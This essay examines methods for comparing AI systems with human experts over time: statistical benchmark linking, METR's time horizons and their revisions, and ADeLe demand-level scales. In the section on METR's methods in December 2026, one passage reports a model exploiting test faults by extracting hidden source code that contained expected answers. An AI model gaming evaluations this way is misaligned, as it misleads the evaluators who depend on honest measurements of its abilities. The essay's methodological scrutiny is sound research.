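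A simpler comparison points the same way. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI bots in each tournament, so it needs no link to find out who is ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of the best bots against the professionals, where zero means a tie:

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
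|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were still ahead in summer 2026, but chance could explain a much larger lead. The questions change every season, so a gap of 18 points in one tournament may not represent the same difference in skill as 18 points in another. A gap near zero is easier to interpret, because harder or easier questions affect both sides. Four of the ten professionals still scored above every individual bot.

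The Metaculus results make it less likely that ForecastBench's finding of rough parity is an artefact of its statistical links. They cannot confirm when AI caught up, because the two projects use different questions and experts.

### How link errors add up

As with NAEP's bridge studies, if the errors in each link are independent, the total error grows with the square root of the number of links. The table uses an assumed standard error of 0.15 logits per link. Its last column shows how long an AI that gains 0.5 logits a year would take to improve by the total error.

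| Links | Combined standard error | Error in the date when AI passes experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 logits | About 4 months |
| 2 | 0.21 logits | About 5 months |
| 4 | 0.30 logits | About 7 months |
| 6 | 0.37 logits | About 9 months |

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. After six links, the margin would be nearly a year and a half in either direction, not counting uncertainty about the experts' original score.

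Two tests can be linked through more than one set of models. If four independent sets connect them, averaging the four conversions cuts an error of 0.15 to about 0.08. The Epoch index benefits from this because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks. But models that share a weakness, such as poor vision, tend to produce the same error, so averaging across sets of such models may reduce the error much less.

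Errors that all go in one direction are worse, because they add up in full. Leaked questions could cause such errors. Suppose the models that link two tests saw part of the old test in training, which raises their scores on it by 0.15 logits, but saw none of the new test. The analyst will attribute the fall in their scores to the new test being harder, and will overestimate its difficulty by 0.15 logits. Every later model linked through the new test will then look 0.15 logits more capable than it is. If this happens at each of six links, AI will appear to have gained an extra 0.9 logits on the experts. Adding more models to each link would not help if they had all seen the old questions.

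The human score usually comes from the oldest test in the chain, so the link error grows as AI improves and more links separate current systems from that test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's new round, superforecasters would answer the same questions as current AI systems, so comparing the two would require no link. The institute could also compare the superforecasters' results with the position the links predicted for them. This would show how far the linking had drifted over two years, provided that superforecasters' ability had not changed.

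## Using human working time as the unit

Linking two benchmarks requires models tested on both, and each link adds error. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has tried to avoid such links by measuring difficulty in hours of skilled human work. A task that takes a professional two hours counts as a two-hour task in any test. Evaluators could then drop old tasks and add new ones without changing the unit.

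Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because benchmarks saturate too quickly for any single one to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with the models of 2025. Their measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time humans need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The model itself usually finishes much faster.

### From timed professionals to a time horizon

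The original suite had 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven eight-hour research problems came from another test, RE-Bench. To measure very weak models, METR added 66 tasks that take seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script.

METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the longer tasks, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. These professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR's staff did the very short tasks. The human data cover over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work.

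The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth gives up, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. When nobody succeeded, researchers estimated the length. RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours long because everyone had eight hours to do as well as possible, and a model passes if it matches the average human score.

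Each model then attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

This is the item response formula with human working time in place of an estimated difficulty. A computer finds the horizon and slope that best match the model's results. On METR's tasks, the slope averages roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length lowers the model's logit by 0.6. A model with that slope and a two-hour horizon would have these chances of success:

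| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives its 80% horizon. An 80% chance is 1.39 logits, which is 2.3 doublings below two hours, or about 24 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

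### What happened when the tasks changed

In January 2026, METR revised its task suite, which tested the idea of a stable unit. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. It also updated 53 tasks, changing the estimate of how long people take for 26 of them, and moved to different testing software.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a substantially different harness, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The table shows six of the 14.

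| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

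These models had not changed, but GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on the old suite to 59 times on the new one. The two models came out 21 months apart, so the old suite implies a doubling every 5.2 months between them and the new suite one every 3.6 months. Because some horizons rose and others fell, no single conversion factor would make the two series agree.

Across all models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to chance differences between runs, and only slightly to the new software. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite better overall. For example, the number of tasks that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31,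 which lowered the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 21 hours to 12.

METR also points out that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval. But it concedes that this interval describes how the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites have most of their tasks in common. A 20% change from replacing only some of the tasks is therefore more worrying than the interval makes it seem.

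The mix matters so much because some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Its horizon would have been much longer or shorter if METR had included more tasks of either kind.

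The old suite showed horizons doubling every 109 days since 2024, or growing tenfold a year. The new suite showed them doubling every 89 days, or growing about 17-fold a year, but most of the difference came from measuring again. Some readers still took the revision as news about AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an online forum, announced that horizons were now growing tenfold a year and called the faster estimates the most relevant part of the update.

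In March 2026, METR corrected a separate statistical mistake by removing a penalty that had made every model's curve too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The values in the table predate this correction.

### Does an hour mean the same in every field?

The time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI even less well across different kinds of work. In mid-2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer through its screen. A model that could do tasks that take a programmer two hours could therefore do only on-screen tasks that take a person one to three minutes.

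Evaluators therefore cannot replace a programming test with a computer-use test and treat the results as one series, even though both are measured in minutes. METR does not claim otherwise, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

In some fields, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. GPT-4o's score on one set of questions about videos fell by only 10% between the shortest and the longest videos, probably because a longer video does not require more steps of reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, as the best models' scores approached the maximum, human time stopped predicting which questions they got wrong. METR excludes a benchmark from its main comparison if the relationship between human time and model success is too weak for most models, which is a sensible way to decide where the unit applies.

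The results also depend on which people provide the baseline. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that one benchmark, because they depend on the human baseline, the type of task and the attempts available for each model.

Even within METR's suite, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily with length among shorter and longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier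 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could have arisen because, over part of the range of task lengths, longer tasks were barely harder than shorter ones. METR estimates a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later. Much of that rise falls within this part of the range.

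### The professionals behind the hours

METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its revised suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench with measured lengths, out of 162 in the revised suite, or about 59%. The share was about 80% in the original suite, so the larger revised suite relies more heavily on estimated times.

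Both kinds of length are imprecise. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

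Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect: it makes tasks look shorter, because people who fail would often have needed more time than those who succeed. Of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original data, 272 failed, and Kwa and colleagues excluded them when they calculated task lengths. They did this partly because measuring how success depends on time for every task would have taken far more attempts, and partly because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to AI. Some lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

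One of the paper's main authors acknowledges in METR's note on the limits of the method that measured task lengths would increase if a failed six-hour attempt counted as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The choice of average matters less, since using the arithmetic mean would raise average task times by about 25%, according to METR's note.

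According to the note, top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals METR hired. Familiarity with the work can matter even more than skill. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real problems from METR's own software to both the software's maintainers and outside contractors. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. On the four problems with recorded times for both groups, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

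AI's success rates on these problems matched what METR's curve predicts from the contractors' times, but were lower than it predicts from the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. If the ratios for those four problems held generally, someone who knew the project could do such a task in 7 to 24 minutes. If a series switched from contractors to maintainers, AI's measured horizon would drop sharply even if AI had not changed.

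METR replies that it had to make judgment calls and that consistency mattered most. This is a good reply for comparisons over time, as long as METR keeps the same conventions, but it has not always done so across its studies. In its comparison of fields, METR increased task lengths to account for human failures where it had the data, but it ignores those failures in its main suite.

### Why the trend is more reliable than any single value

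If every task took people half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. Starting from a 39-minute horizon for o1 and a past doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculate that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. They find that halving o1's horizon would delay that date by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

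This is why METR trusts the slope more than any model's horizon. The task lengths in its suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, so being off by a factor of two or three on some of them has little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports METR on this point. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while an error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

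The argument is weaker for recent years. If METR overestimates how long tasks take humans by a factor of two, but only for the long tasks, it adds one false doubling to the horizons of the newest models. This makes little difference to the almost 12 doublings from GPT-2 to o3, but there were only about 6 from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, so one false doubling would make progress look 20% faster than it was. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher quoted in the note, raised this possibility about the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the long tasks have no human measurements.

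A similar error could arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose the professionals who did the eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. The one-hour group would have needed 16 hours for the tasks now labelled eight hours, so METR would understate progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

The choice of tasks seems to be a bigger problem for the recent trend than how people were timed. Changing part of the suite moved the doubling time since 2023 by 20%, about twice as much as any of ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times.

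### Should the professionals have a horizon too?

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, but it does not include how often people succeed, so it does not measure the gap between AI and experts. A model with a four-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people four hours, and readers cannot tell from its score alone whether skilled people would fail them less often.

Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for their professionals in the same way as for AI and got about 1.5 hours. They consider this much too low. The professionals could be paid for up to eight hours per task, so one might expect a horizon of about eight hours, and many of their failures seemed to result from the pay scheme.

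*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using these success rates anyway. People also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so requiring AI to succeed half the time on month-long tasks might set a standard that no human meets. The post instead looks for the task length at which a model's curve crosses the human one. For GPT-5, it puts the crossing at about 4.5 hours. Its figures imply roughly these success rates:

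| Task length | METR's professionals | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 66% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% |

By this measure, GPT-5 was more reliable than the professionals on all but the longest tasks. The crossing point had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

This is the right comparison to make, but the human data are not good enough to support a conclusion. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, its curve was almost parallel to the human one, and the crossing point jumped to 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people could do 16-hour tasks 50% of the time instead of 22%, the crossing point would fall to 36 minutes. The post reports both numbers and concludes that better human baselines are needed.

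METR's objection to the baselines is convincing for long tasks. Someone paid for at most eight hours will almost certainly fail a 16-hour task, so evaluators can't judge their ability from that failure. But the objection does not justify treating 50% as a human standard. To establish one, evaluators would have to pay people enough to keep working, give them enough time and count the remaining failures.

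### The method in December 2026

METR has warned on its public tracker since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provides little evidence of where a strong model starts to fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated, only weeks after its January expansion.

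Close to this limit, small decisions have large effects. METR's corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced it to about 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on four RE-Bench problems. METR also tested the effect of counting the model as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered the horizon to 9 hours, even though it could only improve the model's results, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched it to the right.

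Cheating has also become a difficulty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks.

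METR published a new assessment on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the rest of the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful.

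Critics argue that the gap between METR's tasks and real work is now the main problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend suggests. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of that trend predicted. Both results make it harder to treat an hour of test work as an hour of research, though they don't contradict METR's measurements, since the tasks are different.

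Kwa and colleagues had looked for such a problem by rating their tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to less messy ones. But no task had more than 8 of the signs, and they thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Their evidence about the trend therefore doesn't cover the work that Naam describes.

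As of December 2026, the best-supported result is still the long-run growth on well-defined software tasks. Extending it to tasks that take a month, or 160 working hours, would require a lot of human work. Three professionals attempting ten such tasks each would need 4,800 hours, nearly twice the total behind the original study, and some of them would fail.

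## Rating what tasks demand

Time horizons reduce difficulty to one number, and an hour of work in one field can be much harder for AI than an hour in another. Evaluators can instead describe in writing what a task demands in several respects. For example, a task might require undergraduate chemistry, simple arithmetic and no insight into other people's thoughts. As long as the descriptions stay the same, evaluators can place a task from 2030 on scales written in 2025, even if it shares no questions with any earlier test.

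The case for such criterion-referenced scales is that AI systems, unlike schoolchildren, do not form a stable population from which to infer how hard a question is. Factor analysis, for example, looks for a few abilities that explain many scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that the abilities it found in language models changed within months as the set of models changed. They therefore estimate each system's abilities from its own results alone. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

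### From written levels to an ability score

Their method, ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Every scale runs from 0 to "5+" and has a rubric that describes each level and gives three examples. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

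GPT-4o, a language model, used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question and settling large disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Agreement was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences such as medicine and engineering. Some questions were beyond the raters' own expertise, so this check is weakest for the questions that matter most in a comparison with experts.

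To measure a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. They fit a curve to the system's success rate at each level, and its ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. On the scale for knowledge of natural sciences, for example, Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of these questions right, and its ability was 4.3. If the test contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at level 5 and its ability would stay the same.

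This protects the score from a change in the mix of easy and hard questions, but not from every change in the test. Suppose a system can meet any single level-4 demand 70% of the time. If the demands are independent, it will pass 70% of questions that make one such demand, but only 34% of questions that make three. A new test with more questions that make three such demands would make the system look less able on all three scales.

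Scores above 5 are also uncertain, because no question is rated higher than 5. For a model that still succeeds more than half the time at level 5, the researchers have to extrapolate. They add an artificial point to the curve, with zero success at level 20, and give it half of the total weight.

The ratings also have to be kept up to date. Zhou and colleagues used one version of GPT-4o and expect better language models to give better ratings. But a new rater might rate the same question half a level higher, which would look like a change in the systems being tested. Evaluators can measure the difference between raters by having both rate the same questions while the old one is still available, as in a NAEP bridge study. Even if the rater stays the same, ratings of how unusual a question is will go out of date once the question or others like it spread online.

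### Rating one question by hand

Romero and colleagues reproduce a PISA mathematics question about a man's footprints. The formula n/P = 140 relates the number of steps a man takes per minute, n, to the length of his pace in metres, P. Given that Bernard's pace is 0.80 metres, students have to calculate his walking speed in metres per minute and in kilometres per hour.

He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute and covers 112 × 0.80 = 89.6 metres, which is about 5.4 kilometres per hour. A reasonable set of ratings on five of the scales would be:

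| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 3 | Several linked steps, and the solver has to work out how steps give speed |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 2 | Middle-school algebra |
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | A few explicit statements to connect |
| Identifying relevant information | 1 | Nearly everything in the question is useful |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | Nobody's thoughts matter |

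Quantitative reasoning has the highest rating, so the question would count towards a system's ability on that scale. Another rater could defend level 2, since the solver only has to multiply and convert units. Bernard's walk is somewhere between the rubric's level-2 examples, such as the price of a $50 shirt after a 20% discount, and its level-3 examples, such as the average speed of a car that travels at three different speeds.

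### Tying the levels to people

A rating of 3 describes the question but does not show how many people could answer it. Zhou and colleagues relied on a rule of thumb that one person in 10^(level − 1) can solve a question at a given level, or one in 100 at level 3. Romero and colleagues try to replace this rule with data. They define the level of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population who would succeed, and B is the base, the factor by which that share falls with each additional level. If p is 1% and B is 10, then L = −log₁₀(0.01) = 2. If only 0.1% would succeed, L is 3.

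The scale's starting point is not fully settled. By the earlier rule of thumb, a question that 1% of people can solve is at level 3. Romero and colleagues calibrate their scales with a version of the formula that adds half a level, which puts the same question at 2.5. A constant shift does not affect changes over time, but anyone who mixes these versions could misstate the number of people who can solve a level-3 question by a factor of ten.

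The human results come from five sources:

| Source | People | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, a 2009 survey | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, an international school test | Pupils aged about 9 to 10 and 13 to 14 | 300 |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | Mostly students, many of them in the US | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a health study | British adults, aged 40 to 69 when they joined | 13 |
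| ReliabilityBench, a test for language models | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

None of these groups represents the world's population, so the researchers use a language model to adjust for the difference. They give it the question, a description of the test-takers and their success rate, and ask what percentage of the world's population would succeed. The prompt mentions age, health, access to education and forgetting after school. For Bernard's walk, the success rate among PISA students was 19%. If the model's estimate were 10%, the question would be at level 1 by the definition and level 2 by the rule of thumb. The estimate would have to fall to 1% for the question to reach level 3, even by the rule of thumb.

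"The world's population" includes babies and people with cognitive decline. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that AI may find this standard easier to meet than one based on healthy, educated people.

### A language model as the human reference

To test the adjustment, the researchers gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as the students in one country, and asked them to estimate the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew. The table compares the models' average errors with the error from using the subgroup's rate unchanged.

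| Test | Error with adjustment | Error without adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points | 6.8 points |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 points | Not given |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points |

The adjustment clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, it gave slightly better results than no adjustment with two models and worse results with three. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates also varied greatly between countries. It was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

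Romero and colleagues argue that the method's unreliability is systematic, because it gets worse as cultural distance from the models' training data grows. The method worked best in mainly Western and English-speaking countries, but most of the world's people live elsewhere. It is therefore least reliable for much of the population it is supposed to represent.

Nobody can check the final step directly, because no representative sample of the world has taken these tests. Disagreement between the language models gives some idea of the uncertainty. On ICAR, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates for the world differed from the test-takers' actual results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34, so the two models' estimates must have differed by about 17 points or more on average.

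A language model may rate a question as hard for people because similar questions are hard for language models. It would then underestimate human success on the tasks where people have an advantage over AI. If a later wave used a newer model for the adjustment, the estimated human level could change even though no one had taken another test.

### What the fitted levels imply

Romero and colleagues used the adjusted success rates to estimate a base for each scale or group of scales. The last column below shows each base applied over the four steps from level 1 to level 5.

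| Scale | Fitted base | How many times fewer people succeed at level 5 than at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed ("volume") | 32 | About 1,000,000 |
| Attention | 17 | About 87,000 |
| *Original assumption for every scale* | *10* | *10,000* |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 2,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 670 |
| Forming new concepts | 3.2 | About 100 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | About 9 |
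| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | About 7 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | About 2.5 |

On the scale for understanding other minds, higher levels came out easier than lower ones, probably because levels 3 and 4 had too few questions. The researchers consider the knowledge scale well calibrated and see no need to change its base of 10. But with a base of 5.1, success at level 5 would be about 15 times as common relative to level 1.

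Some of the fitted lines are hard to believe. With the version of the formula the researchers use for calibration, the line for quantitative and logical reasoning implies that about 20% of the world could solve a typical level-1 question and about 2% a level-5 question. But level 1 in the quantitative rubric includes judging whether 7 apples are more than 5, which far more than 20% of people can do. Level 5 includes designing a statistical test of a new drug while accounting for several confounding factors, which is probably beyond almost everyone. The fit apparently depends more on which questions the five tests contained and how the language models adjusted the results than on the rubric.

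The evidence is weakest for the highest levels, because the source tests were meant for schoolchildren and the general public. Testing more of these people would not help much if the tests contain no expert questions. Small errors in p also change L far more at these levels. An error of 3 percentage points, about the smallest average error in the validation, changes L by less than 0.03 if the true share is 50%, but if the true share is 0.1%, an estimate of 3.1% lowers L from 3 to 1.5.

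Evaluators could avoid this problem by not defining experts as a tiny fraction of humanity. Romero and colleagues note that once the scales are fixed, any group of people can have a profile on them. A sample of chemists could answer chemistry questions with known ratings, and evaluators could infer the chemists' ability from their success curve, as they would for an AI system. A later sample could answer different questions with comparable ratings. This method would not require an estimate for the whole world, but neither study has used it with experts.

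### Tracking models against 13- and 14-year-olds

A 2026 analysis did something similar with schoolchildren. It rejected the extrapolation to the world's population as too fragile and used actual TIMSS results instead. It combined the 18 scales into 10 groups and plotted the abilities of 21 language models against their release dates. It also added two imaginary pupils, based on the international success rates for 183 questions taken by 13- and 14-year-olds. The stronger one is meant to represent someone at the edge of the top fifth, and solves every question that at least 20% of real pupils solved and fails all the others.

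The best models passed this pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of scales that allowed a comparison. They improved at a roughly steady rate, and the highest abilities eventually exceeded level 5 on every group. The tests used only text and included no external tools or Claude models.

The imaginary pupil is probably a stricter standard than a real pupil at the same rank. If pupils' abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one logit, a real pupil at the 80th percentile would solve about a third of the questions that only 20% of pupils get right. The models may therefore have passed real pupils at that rank somewhat earlier than they passed the imaginary one.

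A more serious concern is that the models answered ADeLe questions and the pupils answered TIMSS questions, so only the ratings connect their estimated abilities. If GPT-4o rated TIMSS questions half a level too high, for example because school tests use a distinctive style, the pupils' line would be about half a level too high. Giving the same models the TIMSS questions would be an easy way to check for this, although many have been public for years and may be in the training data.

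### Do people and AI find the same tasks hard?

Statistical linking, time horizons and demand ratings all assume that people and AI systems find the same tasks hard. The *ADELE technical blog* describes this as the premise that a moderate number of basic capabilities underlie all cognitive tasks and may be present in humans, animals and machines. Burden illustrates how such a premise can fail with the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read. The score reveals little about the dog's intelligence.

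Psychometricians call smaller failures of this kind differential item functioning, which occurs when test-takers from two groups have different chances of success on an item despite having the same ability. For example, a reading question about baseball may be harder for children who have never seen the game, even if they read as well as those who have.

One standard check is the Mantel–Haenszel test. Analysts sort test-takers into bands by total score, calculate the ratio of the two groups' odds of success on an item within each band, and combine the ratios across bands. Suppose that, among test-takers who score between 60% and 70% overall, 80% of the people and 50% of the AI systems get an item right. The odds are 4 to 1 for the people and 1 to 1 for the systems, so the ratio is 4, or 1.39 logits. If the other bands give similar ratios, the item is much easier for people than for AI systems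 with similar total scores.

In a comparison of humans with AI, this check can't detect a bias that affects every item equally, because the bias also changes the total scores. It also needs many human and AI test-takers, and repeated runs of one model don't count as separate test-takers.

There is evidence that the same tasks are hard for people and models, but it is incomplete. Romero and colleagues cite *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), also led by Lexin Zhou, which introduced ReliabilityBench. On simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, the models of that time did worse as the tasks got harder for people. But Zhou and colleagues cite the same paper for the observation that models can solve very hard mathematics problems and still fail at some basic arithmetic. These findings are compatible because a strong overall trend can have many exceptions.

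Even a high correlation allows large errors. Suppose difficulty for people and difficulty for AI correlate at 0.8, and each has a standard deviation of one logit across tasks. Predicting a task's difficulty for AI from its difficulty for people would then leave a typical error of 0.6 logits. Averaged over 100 randomly chosen tasks, the error would shrink to 0.06 logits. It would not shrink if the tasks all came from one field and their errors all went in the same direction. An error of 0.6 logits is more than a year of progress for an AI that gains 0.5 logits a year.

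In newer work, Zhou and colleagues used ADeLe's demand ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success 81% of the time on kinds of tasks that were not in its training data, and 75% of the time on whole benchmarks that were not. Guessing would score 50%. So demands that people can understand help to explain when AI fails. The result does not show that a given level of demand is equally hard for people and AI, because no people answered the questions.

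ARC-AGI's human panels are the strongest evidence against a single order of difficulty for both people and AI. People completed the games of ARC-AGI-3, while leading AI systems at first scored below 1%. Yet GPT-5.2 had already far outscored skilled non-experts on GPQA Diamond. If each task were equally difficult for everyone, the more able group would be more likely to succeed on both tests. Both tests use tasks selected in ways that exaggerate this contrast, so the panels show that some tasks are harder for AI than for people, but not that such tasks are common.

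How much harder a task is for AI than for people can also change quickly. If evaluators had measured this gap for the ARC-AGI-3 games when the benchmark came out, and used it to correct GPT-6 Astra's score six months later, they would have greatly overestimated the model's ability.

Defenders of demand ratings could reply that the games require something the current scales leave out, such as exploring an unfamiliar environment. This is plausible, since ADeLe's first version covers only text. But if researchers add a scale whenever people's and AI's results differ, no result can count against the premise. In a fair test, researchers would fix the scales first, then have people and AI attempt new tasks and check whether the same ratings predict success for both.

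### One gap per domain

If the order of difficulty differs between people and AI, a single overall gap depends on how the test's makers weight the tasks, and their choice can determine who is ahead. Suppose AI leads experts by 1 logit on science questions and trails them by 2 logits on unfamiliar puzzles. With equal weights, the experts lead by an average of 0.5 logits. If science questions make up 80% of the test and puzzles the rest, AI leads by 0.4 logits.

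Evaluators should therefore report the gap between AI and experts, and the date AI overtakes them, separately for each domain. The large differences in time horizons between fields also support separate reporting, as does the linked scale on which average people outranked experts. Each domain should be narrow enough that roughly the same tasks are hard for people and AI, which evaluators can check by testing for differential item functioning. It should also be broad enough to provide new tasks for later waves.

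A lead in one domain does not imply a lead in a whole occupation, because real work often combines several demands. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that it will fail because its surplus on the third scale does not make up for its shortfall on the second. Similarly, an AI system that knows more chemistry than most chemists could still fail at a chemist's job if it can't tell which of its own results to trust.

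## Whether the human side can be held constant

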